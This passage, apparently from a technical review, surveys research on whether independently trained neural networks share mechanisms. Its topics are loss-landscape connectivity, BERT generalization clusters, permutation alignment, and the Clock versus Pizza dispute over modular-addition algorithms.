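Here L is the overall loss, ΔL is its rise when the head's weights change slightly, ℓ is the loss on that token, and the covariance is taken over many small random changes to the weights. A negative value indicates that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value indicates that the head hinders the prediction. Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head, and Wang and colleagues mapped the tokens so that those with similar numbers are close together.

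The maps of all four seeds had the same elongated shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. This general likeness is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because in the seed that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation. That direction reflects whether the heads as a whole help or oppose a token. A more specific resemblance is that in every seed the second direction separated repeated sequences from other text, and the heads that handle repetition contributed strongly to it. Those heads were different in each seed (0:1 means head 1 in layer 0):

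| Seed | Attend to the previous token | Attend to the current token | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Seeds 1 and 4 have two induction heads and seeds 2 and 3 have one, so reordering the heads cannot make all four networks match. At a coarser level, all four carry out the same two steps. They mark each token with the one before it, then use those marks to find and continue a repeated sequence. By the end of training, the seeds also handled runs of blank spaces in a similar way, but a group of space tokens had separated from the rest of the map during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues do not know why the seeds differed in this way.

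## Classifiers that end in separate regions of the loss landscape

Researchers can also compare two trained networks without matching their parts, by treating each network as a point in weight space, with one coordinate per weight, and measuring how far the loss rises between the two points. The loss landscape is the loss at every point in this space. Two networks might work the same way if they lie in the same low-loss region, and differently if high loss separates them. Experiments on text and image classifiers support part of this idea, but some networks share a region and still work differently.

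### Loss barriers and linear connectivity

Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained networks with the same architecture. Mixing them in the proportions α and 1 − α gives a network on the straight line between them. With L for the loss, the loss barrier is the largest rise above the same mixture of the two end losses:

barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

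If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.7. Two networks with a barrier of about zero have linear mode connectivity ("mode" is another word for a trained solution). Researchers often call a region without barriers a basin.

The toy task of computing |x| shows both outcomes. Halfway between the network A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and a copy with its two hidden units swapped, the incoming weights 1 and −1 average to zero, so the mixed network outputs 0 for every input. In the family c − ReLU(x + c) + 2·ReLU(x), however, the networks with c = 1 and c = 3 lie on a line of zero training loss. The table gives the mean squared error on the inputs −1 and 1.

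| Share of the way to the second network | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to its swapped copy | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| From c = 1 to c = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and its copy take the same steps, but the barrier between them is 1. There is no barrier between the networks with c = 1 and c = 3, yet they output 1 and 3 for the input −3. So the presence or absence of a barrier does not by itself show whether two networks have the same mechanism.

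*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces research on mode connectivity to studies from 2018, which found that curved paths of nearly constant loss can join separately trained networks. Requiring the path to be straight is a much stricter test of whether two networks are connected.

### One hundred BERT classifiers in two clusters

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model, training each one further on a dataset called MNLI. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence built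 from its words.

The table shows the 100 models' accuracy on MNLI and on HANS pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Test | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all lexical-overlap pairs | | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer", so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
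| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", so the artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor", so the student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On MNLI, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss landscape has many minima that attract training equally, but did not examine the landscape itself.

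Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and measured the MNLI loss on 512 examples at intervals of one tenth along the line between each pair. They first compared the five best and five worst models on lexical overlap. Models within each group were well connected, but a loss barrier separated the two groups.

They sorted all 100 models using the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line connecting two models. If the loss along the line runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because of the hump between the two dips. Clustering the models by this measure gave two groups.

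| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as treating a sentence like a bag of words, with little regard to order, and the larger one as aware of syntax. Even so, the larger cluster's accuracy of 30.1% is well below guessing. Its models tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. A model using this shortcut wrongly concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. A model has to recognize clauses to make that mistake, and the models in the smaller cluster made it less often.

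This reversal is the best evidence that the clusters reflect different strategies. The smaller cluster should not have done better on the clause test if it simply contained poorer models, as its slightly lower MNLI scores might suggest. The lexical-overlap scores alone are weaker evidence, because the gap between the two clusters' means was 1.9 standard deviations of the larger cluster on lexical overlap, compared with 2.5 on MNLI.

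*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) slightly overstates the match when it calls sorting the models by lexical-overlap score essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16%, but some models in the larger cluster probably did too, given that cluster's mean and spread.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Among 100 models trained to recognize duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters, but these differed more clearly on ordinary test questions than on the diagnostic ones. Among 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separate from the rest, and it had the best score on sentences from new sources. Grouping the models by distance in weight space also produced clear clusters, so barriers may not be the property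 that matters most.

More training did not usually move a model to the other cluster. On the duplicate-question task, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss connected the two clusters, but the loss on lexical-overlap pairs peaked partway along them.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which have BERT's architecture but had longer pretraining with a slightly different objective, did much better on lexical overlap and formed no clear clusters. The barriers between them were still about as large as those between BERT models, so barriers can exist without dividing models into groups with different strategies. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the small classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model.

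### Image classifiers with planted cues

In the BERT experiment, researchers had to work out afterwards what each model relied on. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues controlled this in advance in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023) by marking training images with a cue that revealed the class. In their version of CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3×3-pixel box whose position depended on the class. Networks tend to learn such easy cues first. A network trained with the box in every image relied on it alone, while one trained without cues was unaffected by it.

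The definition of mechanistic similarity assumes that independent factors, such as an object's shape, its background and the position of a box, generate each image. An intervention changes one factor and keeps the rest. A network is invariant to that intervention if its average loss stays the same, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A network that is invariant to two interventions is also invariant to their combination, so researchers can test the factors one at a time.

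The definition concerns which features a network relies on, as judged only by its outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore always count as similar, even if they take different steps, as A and C do in the toy task. "Mechanism" has a narrower meaning here than the steps from input to output.

Lubana and colleagues state a proposition that, given enough spare weights, a continuous path without barriers joins any two networks that minimize the loss, even if the networks rely on different features. They also conjecture that two such networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line without a barrier joins them, after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. In their abstract, they present the conjecture as demonstrated, but their proof covers only a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. The support for larger networks is experimental.

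The conjecture does not imply that connected networks are similar, and Lubana and colleagues give linear models as an exception. Suppose two input features x₁ and x₂ always equal the desired output during training. The models 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ and 0·x₁ + 1·x₂ rely on different features, but every weighted average of them also fits the data perfectly.

To test the conjecture, the researchers made counterfactual versions of the test images by removing the cue, moving it at random, or keeping it while replacing the photograph with one from another class. Networks trained with the cue responded differently to these changes than networks trained without it. Curved paths connected the two kinds of network without a loss barrier, but straight lines did not, even after the researchers reordered the units.

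They also fine-tuned networks trained with the cue on images without it. At small and medium learning rates (the size of each training step), the networks generally stayed linearly connected to their starting point and still followed the cue whenever it appeared. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the networks and their starting point, and they stopped following the cue.

This result suggested a way to remove the reliance, which they call connectivity-based fine-tuning. It minimizes the sum of three terms:

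loss = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K

L_clean is the ordinary loss on images without the cue, and K is the number of classes. L_barrier penalizes any difference between 1 and the loss at random points on the line back to the original network, which creates a barrier of limited height. L_invariance penalizes differences, within each class, between the network's average internal activity on images with the cue and on images without it.

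The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks originally trained with the cue in 80% of images. Each method then used 2,500 clean images. In the last column, a high score means that the network classifies images by the cue instead of the photograph.

| Method | No cue | Cue present | Cue moved at random | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
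| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

With the new method, the networks barely relied on the box. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The cue was again in 80% of the original images, and accuracy was 34.6% without the cue and 69.3% with it, so the networks still relied on it considerably. The method's success supports the conjecture only indirectly, because the invariance term directly penalizes reliance on the cue. However, Lubana and colleagues found that both extra terms were important for the result.

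### Aligning units before looking for barriers

A barrier between two networks means little until someone has ruled out reordering, as network A and its swapped copy show. Alignment searches for an ordering of one network's units that brings it as close as possible to the other network. In the toy case, swapping the units back removes the barrier. Real networks have too many orderings to try them all, so researchers use approximate methods. Weight matching looks for the ordering that minimizes the distance between the two sets of weights. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond most similarly.

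In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) reordered neurons to align image classifiers trained from different starting weights. On the line between two trained networks, the error rate rose by about 70 percentage points before alignment and by 3 to 8 points after it. The ordering they found at the end of training also worked for the networks' earlier checkpoints.

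Ainsworth and colleagues had concluded from similar results that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once reordering is taken into account. Sharma and colleagues separate two claims that such statements can run together:

- Weak linear connectivity means that for every pair of networks, some reordering of one connects it to the other. The ordering may be different for each pair.
- Strong linear connectivity means that each network has one fixed reordering, and that all the reordered networks are connected to one another.

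To test the strong claim, they trained three networks, aligned two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. This barrier was much higher than when they aligned the two directly, although it fell as the networks became wider. They concluded that earlier experiments support only the weak claim, mainly for wide networks. If only the weak claim holds, two networks can each connect to a third without connecting to each other in the same orderings, so aligned networks need not fall into well-defined basins.

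A barrier that remains after alignment is also inconclusive, because a better ordering might exist, or a symmetry other than reordering might remove the barrier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also rotated the vector that carries information between a transformer's layers, and adjusted the surrounding weights to keep the outputs the same. With this wider set of symmetries, they found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained Vision Transformers, which classify images, and between GPT-2 language models. Reordering alone had often left barriers. For networks without nonlinear units, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering can connect minima that no path of zero loss would otherwise join.

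Symmetry is unlikely to account for the BERT clusters. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the models' units, the best ordering they found was the existing one, probably because every model started from the same pretrained weights. They did not try rotations, but a symmetry leaves every output unchanged, so it cannot explain why one cluster scores three times as high as the other on lexical overlap.

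### Whether one basin can hold several algorithms

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, argues against assigning one algorithm to each basin. Its main evidence is grokking in networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face). Researchers who examined the internal computations of such a network found that the parts of the general algorithm start forming almost at the beginning of training, while memorization still determines nearly all of the output. The network therefore builds both algorithms during the same descent, whereas the basin picture predicts that it would stay in a memorizing basin until it happened to find a path to a general one. The post leaves open whether this holds for other networks, since this one had far more weights than it needed.

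A commenter replied that points in the same basin must be related by internal symmetries and share the same intermediate representations. Under this definition, a network moves to a new basin whenever it gains a mechanism, and a grokking network passes through dozens of basins. The rule that each basin has one algorithm then becomes true by definition. Researchers could not identify such basins by measuring only the loss, because the loss along a line does not show whether the intermediate representations stay the same.

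Another objection was that the experiments by Juneja and Lubana show that networks share a basin exactly when they generalize alike. The response was that those experiments concern straight lines between networks, and that Lubana and colleagues also found curved low-loss paths between networks that rely on different features.

Even a straight path along which the loss doesn't rise can connect networks that use different algorithms. Suppose that a wider network contains the toy networks A and B (the one with c = 1) side by side and outputs a·A(x) + (1 − a)·B(x). Lowering a from 1 to 0 takes the network from computing A to computing B along a straight line, changing only the output weights and the constant. A and B agree on the training range, so the training loss is zero throughout. Trained networks can also contain two mechanisms at once, as Ahuja and colleagues found when they isolated a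 linear and a hierarchical subnetwork in the same grammar model.

A commenter in the discussion also criticized Lubana's proof that paths exist between mechanistically dissimilar networks. The proof relies on earlier theorems, and the commenter pointed out that one of them assumes that a network of the right size has only one minimum, apart from reordering, which would leave no dissimilar minima to connect. The commenter later concluded that another cited theorem, from 2019, does support the proposition, but requires a layer with two hidden units for every training example, or 100,000 units for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The proposition therefore seems to hold for extremely wide networks. The criticism does not affect the curved paths that Lubana and colleagues found by experiment, or their conjecture about straight lines.

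### When training runs part ways

The BERT models shared nearly all their starting weights, so the order of the examples and the small classifier's starting weights must have sent them to different clusters. To find out when runs separate, researchers copy a partly trained network, continue training the copies with different random choices, and check for a barrier between the trained copies. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this instability analysis and reports that standard image models settle early into one linearly connected region. According to Sharma and colleagues, this happens after about 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10 and about 20% for a larger one on ImageNet.

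Different random choices keep pushing the copies apart until training ends, so this method does not isolate the effect of a single early difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all the later randomness. They made two copies of a network, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on identical data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier between the finished networks. The same change had a much smaller effect after 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point only very large changes produced any barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate made early training more stable, but they did not eliminate the barriers even when combined.

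Weight matching did not lower these barriers. A better alignment method might have, but weight matching usually helps at least somewhat, even for networks that start from different weights. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably differ in function. Copies with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity.

Since curved paths of low loss join many trained networks, runs might be expected to drift from one to another. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why they usually don't. Imagine a valley with a level floor that runs in direction y, and walls whose steepness g(y) varies along the way:

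V(x, y) = ½ · g(y) · x²

The loss V is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0. Training is noisy, because each step uses only a small batch of examples, so a network keeps getting knocked up the walls. Steep walls push it back harder, and on average this drives it towards places where the valley is wide. The noise has the same effect as an extra loss of T·ln g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. If the walls are three times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the network faces an effective barrier of T·ln 3, or about 1.1T, on a perfectly level floor. (The width of such regions may also help to predict which solution training reaches.)

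Di Carlo and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The curvature of the landscape rose along the low-loss paths between trained networks and fell again near the ends. When they started networks partway along a path and kept them on it, training moved the networks back to the nearest end, even where the loss increased slightly. The networks moved faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make training noisier. In runs that shared their first few epochs (passes through the training data), the barriers caused by this noise persisted after the ordinary loss barriers had disappeared.

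Pretraining generally makes later runs less likely to separate, but the effect depends on the model and the task. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on three training sets with one example per class, and found low loss along the sampled straight lines between the resulting models. Kwok and colleagues found exceptions in language models, where the RoBERTa result had suggested that longer pretraining would prevent separation. They fine-tuned copies of BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks that require judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a more recent language model, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

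## Modular addition and the dispute over Clock and Pizza

Trained classifiers usually disagree on some inputs, so it is hard to tell whether they differ in their steps or only in the function they compute. Modular addition avoids this problem. The task is to find (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing a + b by n, as when ten o'clock plus four hours makes two o'clock. Most studies use n = 59, which allows only 59² = 3,481 inputs. Researchers train a network on 80% or 90% of these and test it on the rest. Two networks that get every pair right compute the same function, so any difference between them lies in their steps or their encoding.

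Modular addition became a standard test case because of grokking, the late jump from memorizing the training pairs to answering unseen pairs correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues described the algorithm a small transformer had learned, now known as the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues then reported a different algorithm, the Pizza, in networks with almost the same architecture in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). This result became a well-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that independently trained networks develop similar internal structures. Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors disputed the result.

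### Adding angles and averaging points

The networks convert each number into a list of learned values, its embedding. After training, the embeddings often contain several circles, each with its own frequency f. The number a lies on such a circle at the point (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), where θ_a = 2πfa/n. With f = 1 and n = 59, the numbers go around the circle in order, about 6.1° apart. With f = 2, consecutive numbers are twice as far apart, and 30 falls between 0 and 1.

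The Clock adds the two angles. Since the embeddings hold cosines and sines, this requires multiplication:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b − sin θ_a · sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a · cos θ_b + cos θ_a · sin θ_b

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. The Clock's logit is

Q_Clock = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Attention can supply the products, because it multiplies the content of a token by a weight that itself depends on the input.

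The Pizza needs no products. It averages the two points, which gives

midpoint = cos(πf(a − b)/n) · (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n))

The midpoint's direction is half the angle that the Clock would compute, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU units produce an absolute value, as in the toy network A. If the cosine in front is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling turns that extra 180° into a full circle. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The logit is

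Q_Pizza = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

For f = 1, the numbers a = 10 and b = 20 lie at 61.0° and 122.0°. The Clock adds the unrounded angles to get 183.1°, the angle of 30. The Pizza's midpoint lies at 91.5°, at a distance of 0.86 from the centre. Doubling this angle also gives 183.1°, but every logit is 0.86 times the Clock's. For a = 0 and b = 29, which are almost opposite each other, the factor falls to 0.03. All 59 logits are then close to zero, and a small error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

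Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The table gives the factor for f = 1 and for the three main frequencies in a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined.

| Pair | f = 1 | f = 3 | f = 17 | f = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 20 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| a = 0, b = 29 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

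When Zhong and colleagues removed everything but one circle from this network's embeddings, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of a − b.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are and so can only add. The researchers used two measures to identify each transformer's algorithm.

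Gradient symmetricity is based on how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients:

s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

Here E_a and E_b are the embeddings and Q is the logit of an answer. A network that uses only the sum E_a + E_b responds identically to the same change in either embedding, so s is 1. The Clock multiplies terms from the two embeddings, so its responses generally differ.

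Distance irrelevance tests for the Pizza's extra factor. To compute it, Zhong and colleagues took the logit of the correct answer for every pair and calculated its standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b. They averaged this over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b, and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. They treated values below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

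| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also tested the constant-attention network by keeping one circle at a time and comparing the logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

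To test what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention had the Pizza's measurements, and networks with much of it had the Clock's, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention. There were exceptions to the boundary. After several tries, a very wide network with fully ordinary attention also met the definition of a Pizza. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

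Zhong and colleagues did not publish separate totals for Clocks and Pizzas, but they reported circular embeddings in only 34.3% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which they did not explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) instead describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of this task. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for circularity, which may account for part of the difference.

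### How ReLU units double an angle

Zhong and colleagues checked that the Pizza network doubles angles by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how the layer of ReLU units does so. Write w for 2πf/n. Apart from the Pizza's factor, a unit with phase φ receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where the phase is the angle by which its wave is shifted. Yip and colleagues found that the weight from the unit to answer c follows a wave with twice that phase, cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread phases, their combined contribution would be an integral:

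∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side contains the full angle of a + b, so the layer has doubled the angle. A real network has a limited number of units, and each acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, 512 units covered four frequencies, and the estimates were off by only 3% to 5%.

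They also trained networks from 151 seeds. In 100 of these networks, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In those 100, the estimate's error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account therefore fits most of these networks, but not all.

Over the whole main network, the Clock formula matched the logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though constant attention rules out the Clock's multiplication. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which favours the correct answer exactly where the Pizza is weak. If the second wave adds half as much as the first, the combined factor is |cos u| − ½ · cos 2u, where u = w(a − b)/2. This factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas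 |cos u| alone ranges from 0 to 1.

A network can therefore compute as the Pizza does and produce logits like the Clock's. This weakens distance irrelevance as a test, because the metric measures only the logits. A high value could mean that the network multiplied, or that it averaged and then corrected the result.

### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A network could find the remainder of a + b for each factor separately and combine the results.

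The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues replaced exact remainders with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one circle. On the circle with f = 17, the neighbours of 30 are 23 and 37, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. Units of this frequency can narrow the answer down to a set such as 16, 23, 30, 37 and 44. Units with f = 1 can narrow it down to 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, and only 30 is in both sets.

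Combining frequencies also increases the correct answer's lead. With Clock logits and f = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Adding the logits for f = 17 gives the correct answer a total of 2, and the closest rival, seven places away, gets 1.73. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network adds the waves of m randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer leads all others by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

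m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead above 0.5 (ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.1). The required number grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in transformers with constant and ordinary attention, and in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have layers of ReLU units but no attention.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account by fitting simple waves to the units' inputs and substituting the fitted waves for the real values. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. For n = 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that produce exact remainder classes, in line with the theory. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception to the logarithmic growth. They use all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies, or 29 for n = 59,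 and the researchers do not know why.

The claim that these networks share a single algorithm is weaker than it sounds, because approximate cosets are defined very broadly. Any stretch of a circle counts, and a ReLU unit that receives a wave is always active on some stretch. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave-shaped unit satisfies their theorem about cosets. They also accept that the lower-level steps can differ, and compare Clock and Pizza circuits to two implementations of the same search algorithm that compile to different machine code. The substantive finding is that units in all these architectures respond in waves and that a few frequencies are enough.

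Large language models may divide up addition in a similar way. *A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes groups of neurons in the language model Llama that handle different parts of an addition, such as the remainder modulo 2 or 5.

### Discs, tori and the missing Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a stronger claim in December 2025: the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Their argument starts from the input to a first-layer ReLU unit i, which they model as

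cos(θ_a + φ_i) + cos(θ_b + ψ_i)

where φ_i and ψ_i are the unit's phases for the two numbers. Their theorem describes all the units of one frequency together.

If the two phases are equal in every unit, the input becomes

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) · cos φ_i − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) · sin φ_i

Every unit then depends on the same two quantities in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. They fill a disc when plotted for all pairs (a, b). If the phases are independent, the units depend on four quantities, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, which give the two positions separately. The pairs then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

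The theorem assumes that the units' inputs have this form, that both phases follow the same probability distribution, and that the phases are spread over a range rather than a few fixed values. The assumed form alone rules out the Clock's circle, because a wave in a plus a wave in b contains no product of the two. The case against the Clock therefore depends on measurements of trained networks. Under the theorem, the disc requires exactly equal phases, and any difference, however slight, gives the torus. Real networks with attention can match the disc only approximately.

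Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the most direct measurement, using the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They took the units of one frequency in each network and found that two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, which formed a disc in both networks. The units in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern that researchers had taken as the mark of the Pizza.

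They then trained 703 networks of each of four types, by the count in their appendix: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the embeddings of a and b, and MLPs that concatenate them (place them side by side). For each unit they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly, which indicates its phases. They compared the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

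| Networks compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 |
| Constant attention and adding MLP | 0.097 |
| Ordinary attention and adding MLP | 0.124 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenating MLP | 0.172 |
| Constant attention and concatenating MLP | 0.199 |
| Adding and concatenating MLPs | 0.289 |

The two kinds of transformer were the most alike, although the difference between them was still statistically significant. Counting the holes in each shape gave similar results in networks with one to three layers, with 100 seeds for each. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. In the first layer, the transformers and the adding MLP mostly had discs, while the concatenating MLP had a torus. Later layers in all four moved towards the circle of correct answers.

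Other results in the same paper support Zhong and colleagues. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference. Neither of the older measures separated the two in every case, but gradient symmetricity separated them fairly well. With ordinary attention, a few first-layer units also contained a wave in a + b, which the Clock's multiplication would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention is a weak source of nonlinearity. So multiplication does occur in these networks, but it contributes little compared with averaging.

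### Which claims can be true together

The networks agree or differ depending on what researchers compare.

| Level of description | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Concatenating MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | All correct | All correct | All correct |
| Overall method | A few frequencies, combined | A few frequencies, combined | A few frequencies, combined |
| First layer, one frequency | Disc | Disc, plus some waves in a + b | Torus |
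| Response to changes in a and b | More symmetric | Varies widely | Asymmetric |

McCracken and colleagues can be right that there is one overall algorithm while Zhong and colleagues are right that attention and width change how networks carry it out. But the two sides contradict each other about the first layer. Zhong and colleagues held that ordinary attention produces the sum of the angles, a point on a circle, before the ReLU units act. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured this step directly in the network that had served as the example of a Clock, and found a disc instead of a circle. This is good evidence that "Clock" was the wrong description of that step, at least for the frequency they plotted.

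The Clock formula can still describe the final output. In the conference abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report that both kinds of transformer have Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and in the logits. This agrees with Yip and colleagues' finding that a network with constant attention can have logits close to the Clock's.

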